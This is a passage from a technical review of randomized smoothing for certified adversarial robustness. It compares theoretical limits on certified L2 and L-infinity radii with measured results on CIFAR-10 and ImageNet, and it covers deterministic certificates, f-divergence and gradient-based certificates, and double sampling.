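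Their constants follow from a short argument. Suppose x is at the origin and u is a unit vector. The argument uses the ball of radius R around x, without the cap where z·u > 5R/√d. A point at distance R in a random direction has a component along u with standard deviation R/√d, because its d squared components sum to R² and are equal on average. In high dimension this component is nearly normal, so it exceeds five standard deviations with probability about 3·10⁻⁷. The probability is smaller for points closer to the centre.

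The noise may be more concentrated in some directions. But averaged over all u, the cap holds less than 5·10⁻⁷ of the noise in the ball, so for at least one u it holds less than that. If the ball holds a share p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of all the noise, then for that u the part of the ball outside the cap holds at least p_A.

If the attacker moves the input by 5R/√d along u, a noisy copy stays in the region only if z·u + 5R/√d ≤ 5R/√d, which means z·u ≤ 0. By symmetry this happens at most half the time, so the top class loses its majority and no certified radius can reach 5R/√d.

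So the 5 is a choice of where to cut the ball, and 5·10⁻⁷ is an allowance for what the cut removes. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes this allowance as a margin between the estimated and the true probability. But the argument involves no estimate, so the term would be there even if p_A were known exactly.

### The Gaussian case

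The length of a Gaussian noise vector varies so little around σ√d that every ball containing a sizeable share of the noise has nearly the same radius. The √d in that radius cancels the √d in the bound's denominator, leaving a ceiling of about 5σ regardless of dimension. On CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999, the ball has radius 57.6σ and the ceiling is 5.2σ, while the Gaussian certificate is 3.1σ. On ImageNet the ceiling is 5.03σ.

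The table lists L2 radii on CIFAR-10 in units of σ. In the last row, the cut for each p_A is at the distance that gives the lowest ceiling, and the allowance is adjusted to match.

| | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian certificate | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| Ball bound, cut at 5 | 5.08 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 5.24 |
| Ball bound, best cut | 1.34 | 2.44 | 3.26 | 4.04 |

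Most of the gap between the certificate and the published bound comes from fixing the cutoff at five standard deviations. With the best cutoff, the bound is within 6% of the certificate.

The bound can also be written without d. Dividing the length of the noise vector by √d gives the root mean square of the noise over all the pixels in one draw. The theorem limits the certified L2 radius to five times the p_A quantile of this per-pixel noise level. So with symmetric noise, however its coordinates depend on each other, the L2 radius cannot grow with the image unless the noise per pixel does. The cotype theorem of Yang and colleagues gives a similar ceiling for L1 and L2, constant in d, but only for near-tied votes.

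### A second region, and attacks in other norms

Wu and colleagues' other L2 bound has the form r < (5/√d)·R_x, where the radius R_x depends on both the input and the noise. The base classifier for this bound returns the top class on a union of two regions.

Adding a second region where the classifier returns the top class can lower the ceiling. The classifier behind the ball bound returns the wrong class everywhere outside the ball, even on the side facing away from the attack. Suppose it also returned the top class at every point outside the ball with z·u ≤ 0. The vote after the attack would still be at most one half, because a noisy copy can land in either region only if z·u ≤ 0. The vote before the attack would gain half of the noise outside the ball, so the ball would have to hold only about 2p_A − 1 of the noise, for example 80% instead of 90% when p_A = 0.9. This hardly matters for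 Gaussian noise, but it does when the length of the noise varies a lot. For spherical noise whose coordinates follow a Cauchy distribution, it halves the ceiling at p_A = 0.9.

For Lp attacks with p above 2, Wu and colleagues assume spherically symmetric noise, whose density depends only on the length of z. Every direction is then equally good for the attacker, including the one that changes all coordinates by the same amount. An attack of L2 length 5R/√d in that direction changes each coordinate by 5R/d, and its Lp norm gives the bound

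r < 5/d^(1−1/p) × Ψ⁻¹(p_A / (1 − 5·10⁻⁷))

For Gaussian noise and L-infinity, this bound is about 5σ/√d, the familiar 1/√d rate. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.999, it is 6.0/255, while the tighter of Kumar and colleagues' two upper bounds is 12.1/255. Gaussian smoothing certifies a radius of 3.6/255.

The argument doesn't need spherical symmetry. One can average over the corners of the cube, the 2^d vectors with entries ±1, instead of over all directions u. For a fixed noise vector z, the sum of its coordinates with random signs has standard deviation ‖z‖₂. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound for such sums, the sum exceeds 5‖z‖₂ with probability at most e^(−12.5), which is less than 4·10⁻⁶. At least one corner is therefore a good direction for the attacker. With 4·10⁻⁶ in place of 5·10⁻⁷, the Lp bound holds for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin.

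This argument narrows a gap that Blum and colleagues' variance bound left open for correlated noise and nearly unanimous votes. For 8/255 on ImageNet at the highest p_A that 100,000 copies can establish, the sharper form of their bound required noise of only about 0.1 per pixel, whereas Gaussian noise needs 3.2. The new argument raises the requirement to more than 2.4 for symmetric noise whose length hardly varies between draws. It gives no useful bound for noise that is usually weak and occasionally enormous, such as the mixtures of clean and hidden images, because the ball that holds a share p_A of such noise can be arbitrarily large.

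### Noise per pixel or noise in total

Wu and colleagues plot their ball bound for σ = 1/√d and p_A = 0.999, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* uses the same setting. The noise vector then has length about 1 in every dimension, and the curve falls as 1/√d. The table compares this choice of σ with a fixed σ.

| | Data set | σ | Typical length of the noise | Gaussian L2 radius | Ball bound |
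|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise per pixel | MNIST | 0.25 | 7 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| | ImageNet | 0.25 | 97 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| Fixed total length | MNIST | 0.036 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.193 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| | ImageNet | 0.0026 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

In the lower half of the table, the certificate falls with the bound because the designer adds less and less noise to each pixel. On ImageNet, σ is two thirds of one eight-bit intensity level. In practice, people smooth ImageNet classifiers with much more noise, using σ from 0.25 to 1, and at those values the upper limit on the certificate does not fall as dimension grows. The abstract of *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* nevertheless presents the 1/√d decline as a general property of L2 certificates, and the paper uses it to motivate dual smoothing, which splits the image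 into two smaller ones.

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images allow more noise per pixel. Suppose one version of a photograph has twice the width and height of another. Averaging each block of four pixels in the larger version recovers the smaller one and halves the noise, so the larger version can carry twice the σ and remain as recognizable. The total length of its noise is then four times as large. Keeping that length fixed would instead require halving σ. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review of the field, correctly describes the L2 radius as independent of d, notes that larger images permit a larger variance, and places the curse of dimensionality at p above 2.

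*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives the L2 radius for a family of spherical noises that includes the Gaussian, and shows that it converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as d increases. At σ = 1, the radii are nearly equal to the Gaussian's both at the dimension of CIFAR-10 and at about 150,000 dimensions. The length of such noise varies little in high dimension, so at a given σ each member of the family affects a classifier much as a Gaussian does.

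Two other complaints about L2 certificates in high dimensions apply even if the radius stays constant as d grows. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that the radius does not increase with d, although distances between images do. They use extra information about the classifier to obtain radii that grow as √d under certain conditions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* starts from the constant bound on the radius at fixed variance and considers volume. The volume of an L2 ball of fixed radius shrinks faster than exponentially with d. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 0.58 has about 10^(−4,190) times the volume of the cube of all possible images, though this ratio gives little information about any particular attack. Keeping the volume constant would require the radius to grow as √d, so this complaint is close to the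 first.

### Real images and training with noise

Wu and colleagues also compared certificates with their two-region bound on 100 random CIFAR-10 images, using Gaussian smoothing and a classifier trained on noisy images, and reported a small gap. This tests the bound more than the certificate, since Cohen and colleagues had already proved that, under Gaussian smoothing, no certificate based on p_A alone can exceed σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

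The ball bound's ceiling is 1.7 times the Gaussian certificate at p_A = 0.999 and four times at 0.9, so the two are closer when the vote is more confident. Training on noisy images produces confident votes. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* notes that smoothing an unmodified network gives poor certified accuracy. Lin and colleagues plot certified accuracy with and without noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in 2026 they still call the base model's stability under noise critical.

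Wu and colleagues argue that noise training can alleviate some of the limits in practice. It raises p_A but doesn't change the theorem. At σ = 0.25, no amount of training can raise the radius certified from 100,000 noisy copies above 0.95. A larger radius requires a larger σ, and noise training helps there too, by making the network accurate at noise levels where an ordinary one would fail. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training* proves that training with noise helps only for some data distributions, so the noise a network can learn to tolerate has to be measured on real images.

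## Do measured certificates on images follow the theorems?

At a fixed noise level, measured certificates follow the theorems closely. Non-Gaussian noise gives no larger L-infinity radius than Gaussian noise, and the typical radius on ImageNet is between five and six times smaller than on CIFAR-10. But the theorems don't limit how much noise a network can tolerate, and networks tolerate more noise on larger images. This extra tolerance makes up for the entire loss in L-infinity radius when the same images are compared at different sizes, but for very little of the loss from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

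### Retraining with differently shaped noise

Kumar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether changing the shape of the noise helps networks recognize images, which would raise p_A. They used generalized Gaussian noise with different shape parameters q. For each q and σ, they trained a new 110-layer residual network for 90 epochs on images with that noise. They then drew 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 test images and recorded p_A for the median image. At a fixed σ, p_A hardly changed with q.

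They had no certificates for the other noise shapes, so they put the measured p_A into both of their upper bounds and compared the results with the Gaussian certificate. Theorem 1 gave the tighter bound in every setting except full-size images at σ = 0.12, where Theorem 2 was tighter because it gives a lower bound for very confident votes. Matching the shape of the noise to the attack (q = p) could therefore improve on the Gaussian by a constant factor at best.

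Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise whose level sets are spheres, cubes or cross-polytopes, using the same range of σ for each. At each L-infinity radius, they kept the σ that gave the highest certified accuracy. This is a harder test for the Gaussian than a comparison at equal σ, because other noise can compensate for a poor certificate with a larger σ. Spherical noise still did best. Cubical noise is unlikely to match Gaussian noise this way. Even with a unanimous vote, uniform noise in a cube needs a σ of about 10 to certify a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, while Gaussian noise can do it with 0.12.

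### Why larger images might escape the loss

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise, and illustrated this with a photograph at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The subject is much easier to make out in the larger one. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks of the larger image divides σ by 4, so a classifier that does this first has the same p_A at σ = 2 as a small-image classifier has at σ = 0.5.

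For L-infinity this would cancel the loss completely, because the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, and both σ and √d have grown by a factor of 4 while p_A has stayed the same. The theorems allow this. Kumar and colleagues limit the radius for a given σ, and Blum and colleagues show that a given radius requires noise proportional to √d. If images always tolerated noise proportional to √d, both results would hold and the certified radius would not shrink.

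The argument assumes that a small version of the image is enough to recognize it. Extra pixels that only repeat the same content do not change the L-infinity radius, which depends on the smallest number of pixels needed for the task.

### Shrinking and enlarging CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument by shrinking CIFAR-10 to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. They added noise after shrinking, then repeated pixel values to return the image to 32 × 32, so every network had the same number of parameters. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.12, the certified radius of the median image grew with resolution, even for p above 2, because p_A rose faster than the divisor d^(1/2−1/p).

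This growth can't continue at a fixed σ. At 32 × 32 pixels and σ = 0.12, Cohen and colleagues certified 60% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.25, so the median image has a certified L-infinity radius of at least 1.15/255. At 64 × 64 pixels with the same σ, the sampling cap alone would limit the certified L-infinity radius of every image to 1.05/255. σ therefore has to increase with image size to keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking.

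The experiment shows how much the noise can rise. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 for each image size, and could not certify the median image when the noise was too strong. The table lists the strongest of these noise levels at which they could. The ImageNet row uses the 2019 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which classified 57% of images correctly at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

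| Images | Side in pixels | √d | Strongest workable σ | σ/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shrunk | 8 | 13.9 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, shrunk | 16 | 27.7 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 55.4 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet | 224 | 388 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |

On CIFAR-10, the tolerable noise doubles each time the image's side length doubles, as the averaging argument predicts. This test is coarse because each noise level tested is double the last. If the pattern continued to 224 pixels, networks would tolerate σ = 3.5, but the ImageNet classifiers tolerate only the same noise level as the CIFAR-10 ones.

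Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side. They raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and scaled the L2 attacks used in training in the same way. The curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius nearly coincide for the three image sizes. The researchers take this as support for their theorem, in which the radius is proportional to σ/√d.

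The evidence for the theorem is weaker than it looks, because each L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, which builds the proportionality into the formula. The experiment could only test whether p_A stays the same when σ grows with √d, and it does. This is expected from the averaging argument, since enlarging a CIFAR-10 image adds no information. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Cohen and colleagues' argument than for a limit on smoothing.

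### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues compared the median certified radius at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has larger images, using the certificates that Cohen and colleagues had released for ImageNet. The L2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so for p > 2 the certified Lp radius fell with the dimension d nearly as fast as 1/d^(1/2−1/p).

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 42% at 0.5, which puts the median radius near 0.39. On ImageNet they certified 49% at 0.5, so the median is just under 0.5. The median L2 radius is about a quarter larger on ImageNet, but it would have to be seven times larger to keep the L-infinity radius unchanged. The median L-infinity radius therefore falls from 1.8/255 to about 0.3/255.

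Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to what people use larger images for. Shrunken CIFAR-10 is artificial because the task stays the same at every size and the extra pixels are largely redundant. People usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need them. ImageNet has a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog, and telling them apart takes fine detail, which noise destroys first. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task's need for detail, because the two data sets also differ in their number of classes and in the networks used. Training on ImageNet at several sizes would separate the effects.

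The theorems predict a loss only for p above 2, so the same two data sets should show no such collapse in L1 and L2. The table tests this using L1 certified accuracies from Yang and colleagues, who used uniform noise, and L2 and L-infinity accuracies from Cohen and colleagues, who used Gaussian noise. The L-infinity entries are L2 accuracies, taken at radius 3.0 for ImageNet and interpolated at radius 0.435 for CIFAR-10.

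| Norm | Radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 43% | 42% |
| L2 | 1 | 22% | 37% |
| L-infinity | 2/255 | about 47% | about 12% |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet is the same as on CIFAR-10 in L1 and higher in L2, although ImageNet has 49 times as many dimensions. It falls sharply only in L-infinity. Yang and colleagues take the similar L1 radii on the two data sets as a sign that their theorem, which puts a constant limit on L1 and L2 radii, matches practice.

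### Smoothing led at 2/255 in 2020

The paper in which Blum and colleagues proved their lower bound on the noise also set a record for smoothing. They combined smoothing with TRADES, a training method that penalizes a network when an attack changes its output. They applied the attack and the penalty to noisy images, with σ = 0.12 and L2 attacks of length 0.435, which corresponds to 2/255. The table gives their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

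| Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with TRADES training, 2020 | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training, 2019 | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| Deterministic, 2020 | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Deterministic, 2018 | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Deterministic, 2018 | 52.2% | 62.0% |
| Deterministic, 2018 | 50.0% | 70.2% |
| Deterministic, 2019 | 45.9% | 61.1% |

The 2019 smoothing result is from the models released by Salman and colleagues. Their higher figure of 68.2% at the same radius relied on extra training data, which Blum and colleagues excluded from the comparison. A deterministic method uses the network's weights to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the label, with no sampling or failure probability.

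Smoothing was ahead by almost nine percentage points, even though it has to protect against the whole L2 ball around the L-infinity cube. This was possible because 2/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a small L2 radius. It is also close to 2.1/255, the most that sampling can certify at σ = 0.12, and an image counts as certified at 2/255 only if at most three of 100,000 noisy copies get a different label. No method in the table reached 70%, which Blum and colleagues regarded as the minimum for security-critical uses.

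### Deterministic certificates in 2026

Deterministic methods have improved since then. The simplest, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker can reach and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed attack can change the label. The ranges grow quickly with depth, so networks have to be trained to keep them narrow, which lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Newer training methods combine these ranges with the network's outputs under attack. After training, a search called branch and bound, which takes more computation, splits each unclear case into smaller ones and bounds each of them.

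De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains a certifiable network to produce internal features similar to those of a teacher, a second network trained only against attacks. Such a teacher is accurate, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about it. They certify the 2/255 teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, although it withstands a strong set of attacks on 73% of the full test set. Training with the teacher raises the certifiable network's ordinary accuracy at 2/255 from 79.8% to 81.6% and its certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rises by one point and certified accuracy stays at about 35%.

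Smoothing researchers have mostly worked with L2. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* found only two earlier methods to compare with for L-infinity. Lin and colleagues plot L-infinity curves for CIFAR-10, which they measured on a Raspberry Pi and a small Nvidia board, but their paper is about speed. The smoothing figures in the next table are therefore older than the deterministic ones, which all come from De Palma. De Palma's CIFAR-10 figures are from the first of the six training runs, and the ImageNet figure is an average.

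| Benchmark | L2 radius that smoothing needs | Smoothing | Deterministic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.435 | 62.6% (2020), or 68.2% with extra data (2019) | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 32% (2020) | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 | about 29% (2019) | 14.1%, on 64 × 64 images |

The 32% at 8/255 comes from Zhang and colleagues' modified Gaussian noise, and the 29% on ImageNet comes from Cohen and colleagues' classifier at σ = 0.5.

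At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 the two approaches are close. Deterministic training is two points ahead of smoothing without extra data, and smoothing with extra data is ahead of both. De Palma tuned the training settings on the test images, as is customary in that field, which slightly inflates the deterministic figures. The smoothing results predate the large pretrained networks that people now use for smoothing. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, for example, a diffusion model with 50 million parameters removes the noise from a CIFAR-10 image before a classifier with 87 million parameters labels it. An L2 certificate of 0.435 implies an L-infinity certificate of 2/255, so any L2 gain at that radius carries over, and a current smoothing system may well be ahead at 2/255.

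At 8/255 the deterministic methods lead by more than the table shows. De Palma's 35.5% is for ordinary ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks do better at this radius. Their layers are built so that the output can't change by more than the input does, which gives a certificate directly.

Smoothing struggles at 8/255 for the reason the theorems describe. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the L-infinity cube, but also every attack that moves three pixel values across the whole range from black to white. A smoothed classifier must withstand all of these attacks to get its L-infinity certificate, even though an L-infinity attacker can't make any of them. A deterministic method can be trained and checked on the cube itself. At 2/255 the extra requirement is small, because no single value can change by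 more than 0.435 within the ball. On ImageNet at 8/255 it is much larger, because the ball contains attacks that move 148 values across the whole range.

### Why smoothing still leads on ImageNet

On ImageNet, a 2019 smoothing result is twice as high as the deterministic result of 2026. The deterministic result is for images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. If the shrinking is done by averaging, a certificate for the shrunken image also covers the full-size original, because averaging can't increase the largest change to any pixel. The comparison is therefore fair to smoothing.

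The cause is that deterministic methods need more computation as the network grows. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the time and memory these methods need as infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, while smoothing works with almost any network because it only needs to run the network. De Palma used a seven-layer convolutional network for every data set. On the shrunken ImageNet, it took about four days to train and up to twelve days to verify on one graphics card, and it classified only 28.6% of images correctly without any attack, which is an upper limit on its certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' 50-layer smoothed network classified 57% of full-size images correctly, and the ImageNet version of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier.

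So the lead on ImageNet doesn't contradict the theorems, because they limit the radius and the radius in this comparison is tiny. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a smaller set of 64 × 64 images, although it tests CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of 2019 had an accuracy of only about 12%. Better networks can raise the accuracy at these radii, but they can't raise the maximum certifiable radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* draws 10,000 noisy copies per image by default and uses noise of up to σ = 1 on ImageNet. These settings limit the L2 radius to 3.2 and the L-infinity radius to 2.1/255, even if the network never makes a mistake.

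## Can a certificate escape the limit by using more information about the classifier?

A certificate can in principle escape the limit, but the number of noisy copies it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. On real images, extra information has usually enlarged certified radii by less than a fifth. Kumar, Blum, Yang and their colleagues proved limits on certificates that *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) calls information-limited. Such a certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same p_A, including a half-space classifier that nobody would train. An extra measurement may rule that classifier out.

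### What one more measurement can rule out

Suppose the base classifier returns the top class on 90% of noisy copies of the input at σ = 0.5. A half-space classifier with that share has its boundary 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 from the input, and that is the L2 radius one can certify. At σ = 1 the same boundary is only 0.64 standard deviations away, so the top class would get Φ(0.64), or 74% of the vote. If the measured share at σ = 1 is 95%, the base classifier isn't a half-space classifier.

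In high dimension, measuring the classifier at a second noise level does not by itself enlarge the radius. On CIFAR-10 the noise vector has length 27.7 at σ = 0.5, give or take 0.35, and 55.4 at σ = 1, so the two sets of noisy copies almost never overlap. Both measurements fit a base classifier that has a flat boundary at distance 0.64 for all points within 40 of the input and returns the top class on 95% of the copies further out. Under noise of σ = 0.5 this classifier acts exactly like the half-space classifier, before and after the attack, so the certified radius is still 0.64. An extra measurement helps only if it covers the region that the smoothing noise reaches.

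### Scores instead of votes

Dvijotham and colleagues use an f-divergence to measure how far an attack moves the noise distribution. An f-divergence is the average, over the original distribution, of a convex function f of the ratio between the shifted density and the original one. Examples include total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which f(t) = t ln t. Their method then solves a convex optimization problem to find the distribution within the allowed divergence that gives the top class the lowest average score.

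Besides an information-limited version, the paper gives a full-information one, which uses the distribution of the network's scores over all the noisy copies. If s is the score of the top class, between 0 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian, the Kullback–Leibler version guarantees that the average score after an attack δ is at least

max over λ > 0 of −λ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) − λ ln E[e^(−s/λ)]

The expectation depends on all the moments of s, but an information-limited certificate uses only the mean. Yang and colleagues report that the full-information algorithm is about 100 times slower than the information-limited ones.

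If the network returns only labels, s is 0 or 1 and p_A determines its whole distribution, so the distribution adds no information. Scores can help when they vary little. Suppose all 100,000 copies give the top class a score between 0.55 and 0.65, with an average of 0.6. The average alone certifies 0.25σ. The fact that no score was below 0.55 certifies about 2.5σ, because the attacker would have to move 9% of the noise into the region where the score is below 0.55, which held less than 0.007% of it. Counting votes certifies even more in this example, 3.8σ, because the top class wins every copy.

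*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), by the four researchers who proved the limit for i.i.d. noise, reports that using the distribution of scores gives significantly larger certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than using the average score alone.

Using the classifier's scores cannot change how the certified radius depends on dimension. For any distribution of scores, there is a network with that distribution whose score depends only on the sum of the noise coordinates. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε shifts that sum by ε√d/σ standard deviations. For a given distribution of scores, the L-infinity radius therefore falls as 1/√d.

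More recent work uses f-divergences mainly because they apply to many kinds of noise and attack. *CRFL* (2021) applies them to noise on a model's parameters. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses them against attackers who tamper with training data, where the Neyman–Pearson test becomes intractable and each new threat would need its own derivation.

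### Gradients of the vote

Gaussian smoothing turns any base classifier into a smooth function. Let g(x) be the probability of the top class at x. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the Taylor series of g at any one input converges to g everywhere. The derivatives of g at x therefore determine g at every other point, including the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half the vote. The impossibility theorems don't apply to certificates that use all of these derivatives.

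One can estimate the derivatives from labels alone. The gradient, for example, is

∇g(x) = E[z · 1(the base classifier returns the top class at x + z)] / σ²

where z is the noise and the second factor is 1 or 0. If the copies with wrong labels tend to lie on the same side of x, the gradient is large. If they lie evenly around x, it is close to zero.

But the series converges slowly at the distances that matter. At a distance of r standard deviations, the term of order n can be as large as rⁿ/√(n!), which becomes small only once n exceeds about 2.7r². An attack of 8/255 on ImageNet with σ = 1 has r = 12.2, so a certificate would need about 400 orders. The second derivatives alone number 11 billion.

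Mohapatra and colleagues therefore work out a certificate that uses only p_A and the gradient. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, independently derived the same L2 radius. They show that the worst base classifier returns the top class between two parallel flat boundaries and a wrong class on either side. If the far boundary cuts off a share a of the noise, the vote after an attack of length r is

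Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p_A) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ)

The size of the gradient determines a. At the largest gradient possible for a given p_A, a is zero and the classifier is an ordinary half-space. The extra information helps most at zero gradient, where the two wrong regions are equally large and the attacker can use only one of them. The table compares the L2 radius, in units of σ, with and without the knowledge that the gradient is zero.

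| | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From p_A alone | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Gradient known to be zero | 0.68 | 1.64 | 2.58 | 3.29 |

The gain is at most 28% at p_A = 0.9 and 11% at 0.99. Because the bound is tight, Levine and colleagues call this "a fundamental negative result".

Gradients could in theory help more with L-infinity. The certified region extends furthest in the direction of the gradient and least far in the opposite direction. If the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels, every corner of the L-infinity cube is nearly perpendicular to it, so no corner lies close to the direction in which the region is shortest. But for a given p_A and a given gradient below the maximum, the radius in a perpendicular direction is a fixed multiple of σ, regardless of d. At least one corner makes an angle of 90 degrees or more with the gradient,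 so the L-infinity radius again shrinks as 1/√d. The exception is a base classifier that is almost a half-space and relies on few pixels.

Estimating the whole gradient also takes many copies, about 10 billion on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet, according to Mohapatra and colleagues. At the 2019 speed of 110 seconds per 100,000 copies, a trillion would take 35 years for one image. The L2 certificate needs only the length of the gradient, which their estimator finds with a number of copies proportional to √d. The L-infinity certificate needs the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which again takes a number proportional to d, so on ImageNet they still get the L-infinity radius by dividing the L2 radius by √d.

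Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on the classifiers released by Cohen and colleagues, using 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. The L2 radius grew only marginally. The L1 radius grew much more, although uniform noise still gives a larger one. With 4 million copies per image on CIFAR-10, the L-infinity radius also grew slightly.

Levine and colleagues used a less efficient estimator and saw no significant gain until 10 million copies, even on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They then developed dipole smoothing, which avoids the gradient. For every copy x + z, it also tests the mirror image x − z. If both have wrong labels, they can't both help an attack in a single direction. The certificate uses the probability that both copies get the top class and the probability that only the first one does. Neither probability becomes harder to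 estimate as d grows.

In the best case, wrong copies always come in mirrored pairs, and the certificate equals the one for zero gradient. If the two copies in a pair went wrong independently, the gain at p_A = 0.9 would be only about 2%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues measured modest improvements, mostly with a million copies and for images whose radius was already small. Large radii typically shrank slightly, by less than 1%, because the method has to estimate two probabilities from half as many independent copies.

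### A second noise distribution

In double sampling, Li and colleagues draw samples from a second distribution centred on the same input, and certify against only the base classifiers that match the measured probabilities under both distributions. The search for the worst classifier then has two constraints, and they solve it numerically, which adds 3 to 11 seconds per image. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, the 2023 review, describes double sampling as a possible solution to the dimension problem and notes that few others have tried to solve it.

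With two classes, one extra distribution can be enough to certify the exact robust radius in any norm. If the second distribution covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns the top class, the two probabilities identify that region. But choosing such a distribution requires already knowing the region.

Their main theorem uses a weaker condition, which they call concentration. The base classifier must return the top class at every point, apart from a set of volume zero, in the ball around x that holds a fixed share of Gaussian noise, for example half. This ball has a radius of about σ√d, which is 194 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The smoothing noise has density proportional to

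‖z‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ′²))

with k less than d/2 by at most 15, and with σ′ chosen so that the average squared length is σ²d, as for a Gaussian. For large enough d, double sampling then certifies an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. The corresponding L-infinity radius is 0.02σ in every dimension. At σ = 0.5 that is 2.5/255, twice what ordinary Gaussian smoothing can certify on ImageNet from 100,000 copies.

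The length of this noise varies widely and has a skewed distribution, so more than half of the noisy copies lie within σ√d of x. In the setting that Li and colleagues use for ImageNet, where k = d/2 − 4, about 57% of the copies land inside the ball. An attack of length r raises a copy's squared distance from x by about r², since in high dimension the noise is nearly perpendicular to the attack. The top class keeps its majority as long as more than half the copies stay inside, which holds up to r ≈ 0.29σ√d. With Gaussian noise, nearly every copy lies at a distance close to σ√d from x, so an attack proportional to √d pushes almost all of them out of the ball. Li and colleagues prove that, for such noise, no method can derive a radius proportional to √d from the condition.

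Real networks cannot meet the exact condition for images of different classes, because the images' balls overlap and the base classifier would have to return two labels at the same points. At σ = 0.5, the balls of practically any two ImageNet images overlap, since images are at most √d = 388 apart, which is twice the radius. At σ = 0.25, the balls still overlap for two images that differ by 0.25 on a typical pixel.

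The condition could still hold approximately. At σ = 0.5, less than 10^(−2000) of the volume of one such image's ball lies closer to the other image. For 100 test images, Li and colleagues plotted an ImageNet network's accuracy against the length of the noise vector and concluded that a significant portion of the images may satisfy the condition. Such a test can show that errors are rare but cannot rule them out.

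In simulations where errors occupy a share e^(−d^α) of the ball, the radius grew roughly as d^(α/1.18), so the growth approaches √d only if α is near one half. Showing with 99.9% confidence that errors occupy less than a share η takes about 6.9/η noisy copies with no errors. For α = 0.5, that is about 10²⁵ copies on CIFAR-10 and 10¹⁶⁹ on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues included the sampling error in their simulations, it quickly suppressed the √d growth.

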